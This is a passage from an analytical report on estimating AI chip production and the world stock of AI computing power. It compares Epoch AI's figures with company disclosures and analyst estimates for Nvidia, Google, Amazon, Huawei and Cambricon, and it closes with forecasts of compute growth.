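| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | +9% |
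| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | +6% |
| Google or Broadcom, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | −27% |
| Google or Broadcom, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | −16% |

Broadcom also makes chips for Meta, which could explain part of the last two gaps. If Google used about 90% of Broadcom's wafers in 2025, in line with its share of custom-chip revenue, JP Morgan's figure for Google alone would be about 86,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's. The same adjustment for 2024 gives about 62,000, leaving more than half of the gap unexplained. Epoch AI may have counted too few TPUs that year, or JP Morgan too many.

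#### When demand reached 99% of supply

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025. That is consistent with reports of a severe shortage, but it leaves almost no margin for error, because the remaining 1% was only slightly more than 1,000 of the roughly 125,000 wafers that packagers could process that quarter.

The capacity figures are much less precise than that. Modelled demand would have been about 106% of supply at the low end of the SemiWiki ranges, which is impossible, and about 93% at the high end. Epoch AI calls the quarter "fragile" because demand exceeds supply in many of its simulations. One reason may be that Epoch AI assumes Nvidia finished most of the stranded H20s in early 2025. If Nvidia made them more gradually, demand in that quarter would fall.

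Epoch AI finds almost no chance that the designers' estimated demand exceeded total CoWoS supply over all of 2025. Timing errors matter less over a year, because a wafer assigned to the wrong quarter usually still falls in the same year.

The check can also show whether Nvidia's higher Blackwell count is feasible. The 460,000 chips missing from Epoch AI's estimate would have needed about 30,000 more wafers. About 3,000 were spare from October 2024 to March 2025, and about 40,000 from April to August. Nvidia's count is therefore feasible if TSMC packaged most of the missing chips after March and smaller designers left enough capacity free.

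### Is agreement independent confirmation?

Epoch AI expresses "a fair amount of confidence" in its annual estimates because they match figures from several analysts, including JP Morgan, TrendForce and SemiWiki. It describes these figures as independent, but some are not fully independent.

SemiWiki supplies the capacity figures in Epoch AI's model and also serves as a check on the results. Epoch AI's estimate for AMD is 8.6% of CoWoS supply, close to SemiWiki's 8%. Both percentages use SemiWiki's estimate of total capacity, so they would still be close even if that total were badly wrong. The comparison still provides some evidence about how many wafers AMD uses, because Epoch AI derived that number from AMD's sales.

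The banks and research firms may also share sources. Many of them talk to the same suppliers and can read one another's notes. If one contact at a packaging company gives several analysts the same wrong number, their forecasts will agree and all be wrong.

Statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose $n$ estimates each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. The typical error of their average is

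$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging five estimates cuts the typical error by 55% if their errors are uncorrelated but by only 8% if the correlation is 0.8, and outsiders don't know the real correlation.

Agreement between estimates is more convincing when they rest on different kinds of evidence. Epoch AI's estimate of 377,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2025 starts from revenue and chip prices. The estimate of 400,000 starts from packaging capacity and Nvidia's share of it, and Morgan Stanley's is 425,000. Both methods need the number of packages per wafer to arrive at a chip count, but a mistake about prices would not affect the capacity figures. Adding wafers for the Blackwells missing from Epoch AI's estimate would bring it to roughly 400,000, so Nvidia's disclosure, like the packaging evidence, suggests that the estimate is low.

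Epoch AI's memory estimates match TrendForce's well for Nvidia but less well for smaller buyers. TrendForce estimates that in 2025 AMD bought 10% of HBM by value, Google 9% and Amazon 8%. Epoch AI's figures are 7%, 8% and 6%. All three are lower, which could mean that Epoch AI counts too few of these companies' chips. But Epoch AI doesn't include memory that Google's and Amazon's suppliers held in stock, so its figures for those two should be somewhat low even if its chip counts are right.

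### How far to trust the error ranges

Epoch AI's intervals typically run from two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. An interval that wide would have included Nvidia's counts of Hoppers and Blackwells but missed Amazon's count of Trainium2s. Even well-calibrated intervals would have a 27% chance of at least one miss in three independent tests. Three cases are too few to judge whether the intervals are too narrow, especially since the answer was already known in two of them.

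The intervals also don't allow for mistakes in code or data. Besides the Nvidia pricing error, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records an April 2026 correction to data on Oracle's chips. The mistake had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the estimated world total. Epoch AI's separate sales database gave a lower total.

Even an accurate unit count would not reveal every error in an estimate. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU model after experts told it that Google had switched to newer versions faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but it raised their estimated total computing power by 36%. If Google had published the number of TPUs without a breakdown by version, the old model would have looked accurate.

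Google does not disclose its TPU volumes, and Epoch AI checks its AMD estimates against other analysts' figures rather than a count from AMD. Nvidia's totals leave out its chips for China, although the H20 write-down indirectly supports part of the estimate for those chips. Estimates for Amazon's older chips are especially uncertain. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Amazon's suppliers made about 200,000 first-generation Trainiums and Inferentias (Amazon's chips for running models) in 2024, while Omdia's imply about 1 million. Even 1 million would make up only about a fifth of the computing power of Amazon's own chips, because these older chips are weak.

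The table lists the estimates that a company's figure can test, followed by chips whose counts remain untested.

| Chips | Estimate | Company's figure | Error | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper outside China, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% | Weak: prices adjusted towards the figure |
| Blackwell outside China, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% | Moderate: figure already known, gap left in place |
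| Trainium2, first estimate from data centres | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | +79% | Strong: published before the figure |
| Trainium2, later data-centre model | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | +36% | Weak: published after the figure |
| Trainium2, from Morgan Stanley's forecast | 1.38 million | 1.4 million | −2% | Moderate: made in advance, but ignores delivery time |
| Trainium, year to early 2026 | 1.27 million | Over 1.05 million | Unknown | Weak: minimum only |
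| Nvidia H20, 2024 | About 1 million | – | – | Not tested |
| Nvidia Rubin, to October 2026 | 180,000–460,000 | – | – | Not tested |
| Google TPU, Broadcom's fiscal 2025 | 2.8 million | – | – | Not tested |
| AMD Instinct, 2024 | 360,000–520,000 | – | – | Not tested |
| First-generation Trainium and Inferentia, 2024 | 200,000–1 million | – | – | Not tested |

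## Estimating Chinese production

Chinese accelerators are harder to count than American ones. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, does not disclose how many Ascend accelerators it makes. SMIC, the Chinese foundry (contract chipmaker) that makes their logic dies, does not publish its yield. Outsiders have to rely on leaks and on estimates of how many parts Huawei can get.

Several parties also have reasons to favour a high or low estimate. US officials can cite a low one as evidence that export controls work, while companies that want to sell chips to China can cite a high one as evidence that the controls don't work. Huawei has to convince customers that it can supply them, but a reputation for success could bring tighter controls. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a Reuters report of 10 June 2025 in which Huawei's chief executive said the United States was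 exaggerating the company's achievements in AI chips.

### The estimates for 2025

Two days after that report, Jeffrey Kessler of the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Most other estimates are much higher. The research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and 910C models (figures relayed by Epoch AI). SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated 805,000. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 for the 910C alone, in an article reprinted by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

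The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so the same number of chips can contain different numbers of dies. In the table, a 910B counts as 0.35 H100-equivalents and a 910C as 0.77, the ratios implied by Epoch AI's central estimates.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All chips | Logic dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 200,000–400,000 | 70,000–150,000 |
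| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 (inferred) | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | up to 1 million | up to 370,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million | 390,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | 560,000 |

Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to produce up to 1 million dies in 2025. The 300,000 910Cs account for 600,000 of them, and the rest would be enough for 400,000 910Bs. Bloomberg's figures for 2026 support this reading. Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies, which adds up to the reported 1.6 million dies. So Bloomberg and Bernstein roughly agree, and the gap between 300,000 and 700,000 comes from counting only the 910C instead of both models.

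SemiAnalysis's estimate is only 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips, but 39% higher in dies and over 40% higher in computing power, because it includes far more 910Cs.

Epoch AI estimated about 800,000 chips, of which 600,000 were 910Cs. It followed SemiAnalysis, which had published much more detail than the others, so the two estimates are not independent. TrendForce relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of more than 800,000 deliveries. The bank Mizuho predicted 700,000, including an older model, the 910A, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

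Secondhand figures need checking against the original estimates. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives SemiAnalysis's estimate for 2025 as 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. That is far below the 805,000 that Patel and colleagues gave for 2025, but close to the number they expected Chinese-made memory to support in 2026.

#### What the Commerce Department counted

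Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips may cover only those made entirely in China, whereas SemiAnalysis also counts Ascend chips with dies from TSMC. But the 200,000 chips could not all have had Chinese HBM. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites a projection that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 40,000 would be enough for 5,000 chips.

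The 200,000 figure could refer only to chips with logic dies made in China. Ascends with TSMC dies could then explain the whole gap between 200,000 and 800,000, since Huawei had enough of those dies for 600,000 more chips. But Kessler is not reported to have limited the figure in this way, and Patel and colleagues think it is wrong.

### Where the dies came from

For the 910C, supply-side estimates take the lower of two limits, one from logic dies and one from memory. If $T$ is the stock of TSMC dies, $L$ the number of SMIC wafers and $Q$ the number of HBM stacks, with dies per wafer $D$ and the die and packaging yields $y_d$ and $y_p$ as before, then

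$$N = y_p \times \min\left(\frac{T + L \times D \times y_d}{2},\ \frac{Q}{8}\right)$$

Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but phone processors and other companies' accelerators use the same production lines. According to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), each die in a 910C measures about 665 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer.

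SMIC's yield is much less certain. Mizuho estimated about 30% for the 910C, while the Institute for Progress cites reports of 5% and 20%. SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's, and export controls keep the company from buying the most advanced lithography machines. The table uses Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of Huawei's packages work.

| Die yield | 910Cs from 10,000 wafers | Wafers a month needed for 653,000 910Cs a year |
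|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,000 | 34,000 |
| 20% | 64,000 | 8,500 |
| 30% | 96,000 | 5,700 |

SMIC could supply all the 910Cs in SemiAnalysis's estimate with less than a fifth of its advanced capacity at a 20% yield, but would need three-quarters of that capacity at a 5% yield. If Mizuho's 30% yield figure already includes packaging losses, 10,000 wafers would make 120,000 910Cs instead of 96,000.

SMIC's yield may hardly affect estimates of 2025 production. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC by ordering through another company, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they cost roughly $500 million. At an illustrative price of $10,000 per wafer, that would buy 50,000 wafers, with 58 working dies on each. This implies a yield of 73%, which is plausible for TSMC, so the cost and the number of dies are consistent.

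Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Those chips and the 805,000 estimated for 2025 contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed 2.5 million to allow for packaging losses. It could therefore have made all the Ascends in both estimates without any dies from SMIC.

That fits the physical evidence. According to the Institute for Progress, all known teardowns of Huawei's accelerators up to October 2025 had found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series dies. A few teardowns can't rule out SMIC dies in other chips, but they mean that estimates of SMIC's output rested mostly on models of its factories.

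Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce "1M 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs" in 2025, more than Huawei could pair with memory. If they were counting finished chips, that would be about 2.5 million dies, because each 910C contains two. McGuire gives SemiAnalysis's figure as 1.5 million dies, so the estimate differs by a million dies depending on which unit was meant.

#### Yield after the 910C

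Yield matters more from 2026, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of that year. Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 950, also has two logic dies, but Epoch AI estimates that each is only about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield.

Epoch AI illustrates how die size affects yield with a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, assuming that 70% of its dies work. At the same defect density, about 18% of Ascend 910C dies and 35% of Ascend 950 dies would work. More of the 950's smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so one wafer would make about 25 950s but only seven 910Cs, before packaging losses. An analyst who applied the 910C's yield to the 950 would underestimate the number of 950s by about half.

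### Memory as the limit

Patel and colleagues consider HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. They estimate that China obtained 13 million foreign stacks, mostly by stockpiling before the US controls. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch AI used the same stockpile to estimate how much HBM Huawei had left at the start of 2026.

| Step | Memory |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks of 16 GB | 208 million GB |
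| Huawei's assumed share, 80% | 166 million GB |
| Used in late 2024 and 2025 for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 122 million GB |
| Left for 2026 | 45 million GB |
| 910Cs this could supply, after packaging losses | 280,000 |

The result is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. Raising or lowering that share by ten percentage points changes the number of remaining 910Cs by 130,000. The calculation also can't confirm the 2025 count, because Epoch AI had to assume that count to work out how much memory Huawei had used.

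If Huawei did have that much memory left, something besides HBM also limited production in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that joining two dies in one package was difficult and partly explained the shortage of 910Cs. Huawei may also have saved some memory for 2026.

### Cambricon's published numbers

The output of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is much easier to estimate because its annual report lists the units it produced (127,673 in 2025) and sold (117,436). Nearly all its revenue comes from the Siyuan 590, an accelerator for data centres, but the totals also include small, cheap "edge" chips for other devices. Epoch AI uses the report's growth rates and revenue breakdown to subtract the edge chips.

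| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All units sold in 2024 | 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 | 38,943 |
| Siyuan 590s sold in 2024, assumed equal to all units produced | 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 | 25,042 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 | 38,943 − 25,042 | 13,901 |
| Average price of an edge chip | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,901 | 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.393 million yuan ÷ 471 yuan | 7,204 |
| Siyuan 590s sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,204 | 110,232 |

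The weakest step is assuming that every unit produced in 2024 was a Siyuan 590. However, independent estimates for that year were similar to the assumed total, at 25,000 to 26,000 units. Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, also reportedly bought about 20,000 of the chips, or 80% of the assumed total, which is close to the customer's 79% share of Cambricon's revenue.

Mistakes about edge chips have little effect on the estimate of Siyuan 590 sales. Cambricon sold 103,000 Siyuan 590s in 2025 if edge chips cost half what Epoch AI assumes, and 114,000 if they cost double. The total can't exceed 117,436 unless Cambricon counts a server with several accelerators as one unit. That probably isn't common, because the average revenue per unit, about 58,800 yuan ($8,510), is close to the reported market price of a single chip.

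Cambricon's figures also provide a rare test of an estimate based on Chinese wafers. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, about a quarter of what it sold. The bank dated chips by when SMIC started their wafers, about eight months before the finished modules were ready. This delay makes the gap harder to explain, because Cambricon was growing quickly and should have had fewer wafers in production eight months earlier. Cambricon may have had older dies in stock, or the bank may have underestimated SMIC's output.

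Cambricon's disclosure covers only a small part of Chinese production. Cambricon's 110,000 chips amount to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 for Huawei in 2025. Bernstein estimated that all other Chinese designers together made half as much as Huawei.

### Huawei's revenue as a check

Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Arámburo of Reuters. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, the Commerce Department's figure, the average price was $37,500. Nvidia charged about that much for a GB200, which is more than three times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. The 200,000 figure therefore looks too low as a count of all Ascend chips, unless the revenue included a lot of other equipment.

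But 800,000 may be too high. It implies an average price of about $9,400, not much more than Cambricon charged for a chip with a third of the 910C's computing power. If Huawei charged as much per H100-equivalent as Cambricon did, $7.5 billion would buy only about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or 300,000 chips if all of them were 910Cs and none were 910Bs.

Huawei may have charged less than Cambricon for the same computing power. It also planned to reserve about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects, which might not appear in chip revenue. The *Financial Times* figure comes from unnamed sources and is too weak to replace the higher estimates, but it is a reason to treat 800,000 as less certain than the agreement between Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and the *Wall Street Journal* suggests.

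### The picture at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 report has the most complete published model of Huawei's production that year. It estimates production of 1.5 million Ascend chips, based on the memory available for each chip type.

| Model | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
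| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

Half of this total is a reported production target of 750,000 units for the 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives that target and reports that full-scale shipments would begin only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but the match is weak confirmation because both figures draw on Huawei's plans.

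The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows for this gradual increase and for a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Without these two adjustments, the estimate would be almost a million chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips are the 96 GB version of Huawei's 950DT. The same memory would be enough for only 160,000 of the 144 GB version.

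Smuggled HBM accounts for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips, including 150,000 of the 910Cs. Epoch AI calls this part of its model "highly uncertain and speculative".

The number of Huawei chips rises 88% from 2025, but their total computing power rises by only about two-thirds, to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 950 performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, while Epoch AI counts a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's for the year, with an upper bound of 6%.

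Forecasts for 2026 have risen sharply.

| Published | Source | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues, using only Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | 700,000 |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 1 million, or 2 million in a high scenario |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million |

The main reason is that Huawei found a way around the memory limit. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower kinds of memory as unsuitable for the leading AI models. But slower memory matters less during prefill, when a model processes a user's input, and Huawei designed the 950PR for that stage. Patel and colleagues' forecast for chips with Chinese HBM is still close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although Epoch AI started from SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates.

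Revenue again suggests a lower count. In the spring, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it had already received. That is $8,000 per chip if it sells 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, and at that price the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Later orders and price increases could explain some of the difference. Tom's Hardware reported that the 950PR's price had already risen by about 20%.

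Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 units, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. Only up to 300,000 of those are Siyuan 590s or their successor, the 690, so that is the figure to compare with the 110,000 sold in 2025. JP Morgan forecast 300,000 to 350,000 for 2026.

Huawei said in September that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), so supply is still a better guide to its output than demand. It plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). Analysts will then need new estimates of die size, yield and memory per chip, and Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM stockpile to be gone by then.

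## The world stock of AI computing power and forecasts of its growth

Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts convert the number of each chip into H100-equivalents before adding them up to get a world total. Nvidia's B300, for example, performs more than seven times as many 8-bit operations per second as Huawei's Ascend 910B. The table shows this conversion for some of the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025, using estimates that Epoch AI made in January 2026.

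| Chip | Number sold | H100-equivalents per chip | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 0.93 | 676,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 0.77 | 115,000 |
| AMD MI350X | 36,000 | 2.33 | 85,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 50,000 | 0.34 | 17,000 |

Google received 35% more v6es than Nvidia sold B300s, but the B300s had twice as much computing power in total.

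Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, gives 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia in the last quarter of 2025, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. These add up to about 4.5 million for the quarter.

The world total can be more accurate than most of the individual makers' totals that are added to produce it. Epoch AI's interval for Nvidia's B300 extends about 17% either side of the central estimate, which is narrower than most of its intervals. If Nvidia's total is accurate to within 17% and every other maker's to within 40%, the world total is accurate to within about 14% when the errors are independent, or 25% when they all go the same way. Adding up several quarters improves accuracy less, because an analyst who sets Nvidia's prices too high will count too few chips in every quarter.

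### Which chips to count

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered chips and does not subtract retired ones. Retirements have made little difference so far. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's and Google's sales in 2022 and 2023 total 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the world total of about 20 million would have been 8% lower.

Retirements would matter more if growth slowed. When sales grow by a factor of $g$ every year, the share of all computing power ever sold that is more than $L$ years old is $g^{-L}$. Chips more than four years old make up less than 3% of the total at 2.5-fold annual growth, but would make up 41% at 25% annual growth.

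Epoch AI also leaves out several makers, which it thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models much weaker than an H100. Intel hoped to sell up to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's. Epoch AI doubts that Intel sold nearly that many, and even 250,000 would have added only about 1% to the world total.

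Delays between sale and use have a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after their sale, but 12 million if they take two quarters. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale to a server maker well before a company like CoreWeave receives the machine, so the full delay can be longer.

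The table shows how the total for the end of 2025 depends on these choices. The last row adds the finished Hoppers and Blackwells in Nvidia's January 2026 inventory, as estimated earlier from its accounts.

| What the total includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips running, with a two-quarter delay | 12 million |
| Chips running, with a one-quarter delay | 16 million |
| Chips delivered | 20 million |
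| Chips delivered, if the missing makers have a 10% share | 22 million |
| Chips delivered, plus Nvidia's finished stock | 22–23 million |

An analyst estimating how much AI the world could run on that date should use one of the first two rows. The last row is closer to what factories had produced.

### The published totals

Epoch AI published its first world total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents, on 8 January 2026 (The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). By May its figure was about 20 million. Most of the increase came from covering a longer period. The first total used Nvidia's results only up to October 2025, while the second ran to the end of the year. Companies had also shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, but the two numbers match only because chips stronger than an H100 happened to balance the weaker ones.

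Epoch AI's later growth figures imply a total of about 31 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. Makers had sold about 12 million by mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the total grew 2.6-fold over the following year. Starting from the 20 million at the end of 2025 gives a similar total of about 33 million. This assumes that quarterly additions grew from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 at Epoch AI's trend of 2.5-fold a year, which adds 12.8 million in the first half of 2026. With an error of 25% either way, the 31 million estimate ranges from 23 million to 39 million.

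### When the mix of chips is wrong

Computing power can be less certain than the number of chips, because it also depends on which versions of a chip a maker sold. For example, in January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates, raising computing power by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%.

The table shows how that can happen, using Epoch AI's median prices.

| TPU version | Chips per $1 billion | H100-equivalents per $1 billion |
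|---|---|---|
| v5e | 370,000 | 73,000 |
| v5p | 166,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | 246,000 | 229,000 |
| v7 | 85,000 | 199,000 |

Moving $1 billion of spending from the v5e to the v6e reduces the number of chips by a third but triples their total computing power. The revision still raised the estimated number of TPUs, partly because Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin, which reduced the estimated cost of each chip. Epoch AI's *Changelog* reports that estimated spending rose by less than 3%. An analyst could therefore have known almost exactly how much Google had spent and still been badly wrong about how much computing power it had bought.

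Judging by Epoch AI's revised figures, the change to its Google estimate added roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents to the world total. Its March cut to the count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips removed about 740,000. The world total therefore barely changed, although the estimates for Google and Amazon changed a lot.

### A different yardstick

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. The chips added that year had 3.6 times the agent capacity of the mid-2025 stock and 1.6 times its 8-bit computing power. Per 8-bit operation, the new chips could therefore do about 2.25 times as much agent work as the older ones (3.6 ÷ 1.6).

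A forecast based on H100-equivalents would have greatly underestimated growth in the number of AI agents the world could run. But the index covers only running models, so it is a poor guide to how quickly companies could train larger ones.

### Doubling every seven months, or nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This is the same as doubling every seven months. In October Epoch AI reported that new capacity was doubling every nine months. A growth factor of $g$ a year converts to a doubling time in months as

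$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI fitted both trends to the computing power sold in each quarter, although from the headlines the first figure appears to describe the total stock and the second new sales. The trends differ because they cover different periods. The January trend includes 2023, when demand for H100s surged after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly sales grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. The October trend starts in 2024, and sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since then.

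The stock can grow faster or slower than sales for a while. If $K$ is the stock at the start of a year and $A$ is the amount that makers add during it, the stock grows by a factor of $1 + A/K$. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so makers added about 13 million H100-equivalents to a stock of about 7 million. If sales grew 2.5-fold to 33 million in 2026, the stock would grow from 20 million to 53 million, or 2.7-fold. In 2027 the stock would grow 2.6-fold, and its annual growth would keep getting closer to 2.5-fold as long as sales kept growing at that rate.

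Two other figures from Epoch AI are easy to confuse with these. The record for computing power at a single data centre has also doubled every seven months, but that trend starts in August 2024 and covers only the largest site. In an older estimate, the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
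| Total computing power of Nvidia's chips | Since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Computing power sold per quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World stock | 2025 | 3× | 8 months |
| World stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 9 months |
| Capacity to run agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5 months |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

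Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the stock would reach 218 million two years later if it grew 3.3-fold a year, or 125 million if it grew 2.5-fold. The lower rate is the better baseline, because the 2023 surge began from a very small market and is unlikely to happen again. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin, which brought in no revenue until after July 2026.

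### Forecasts of packaging capacity

Analysts forecast the stock either by extending a past trend or by estimating how many chips factories will be able to make, usually starting with forecasts of CoWoS capacity.

The early forecasts were much too low. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) looks back at old forecasts for the consultancy Creative Strategies. According to one from August 2023, industry capacity would be 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, and there was little chance that packaging would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. The table compares this and later forecasts with more recent figures for TSMC. The recent figures are also estimates, and the last row compares one forecast with another.

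| Forecast made | Period forecast | Wafers a month | More recent figure | Recent figure ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 70,000 | 2.3–2.8 |
| End of 2024 (SemiWiki) | End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 70,000 | 0.9–1.1 |
| January 2025 | End of 2025 | Over 80,000 | 70,000 | Below 0.9 |
| End of 2024 (SemiWiki) | End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | 130,000 | 1.2–1.4 |
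| May 2026 (Morgan Stanley) | End of 2027 | 165,000 | 200,000 | 1.2 |

The forecasts made about a year ahead were close, and one was too high. Those made two years ahead or more were too low. The August 2023 forecast looks slightly better when compared with average capacity in 2025, but that average, about 54,000 wafers a month, is still about twice the forecast figure.

The 2.68 million wafers forecast for all packagers in 2027 equal 223,000 a month. Even Morgan Stanley's higher figure of 200,000 for TSMC implies that the company's expansion will slow. Its capacity nearly doubled in both 2025 and 2026, but an increase from 130,000 to 200,000 would be only 54%. Either TSMC is running into limits on how fast it can expand, or analysts are again being cautious about distant years. The shortage of 3 nm wafers makes the first explanation more plausible than it was in 2023, since TSMC plans wafers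 and packaging together.

More wafers also do not mean proportionately more chips. By Morgan Stanley's figures, one CoWoS wafer holds 27 H200s, 14 B300s or eight Rubins. But the 14 B300s together have about 35 H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with 27 for the H200s. If Rubin is six times as powerful as an H100, as one early forecast assumed, the eight Rubins would have 48. An analyst can therefore overestimate the number of chips and still underestimate their total computing power.

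### The AI 2027 forecast

That forecast of Rubin's speed comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimates how much computing power would be available. It was part of the research for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people. Most of *Compute Forecast* is based on the supply chain rather than on the scenario's predictions about AI.

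Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year for a given area of silicon. Dean also assumed that packaging and memory capacity would each double every year, then divided by 1.2 because new designs are harder to make. On these assumptions, chip production would grow about 1.65-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 2.2-fold annual growth in computing power, enough to take the world from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

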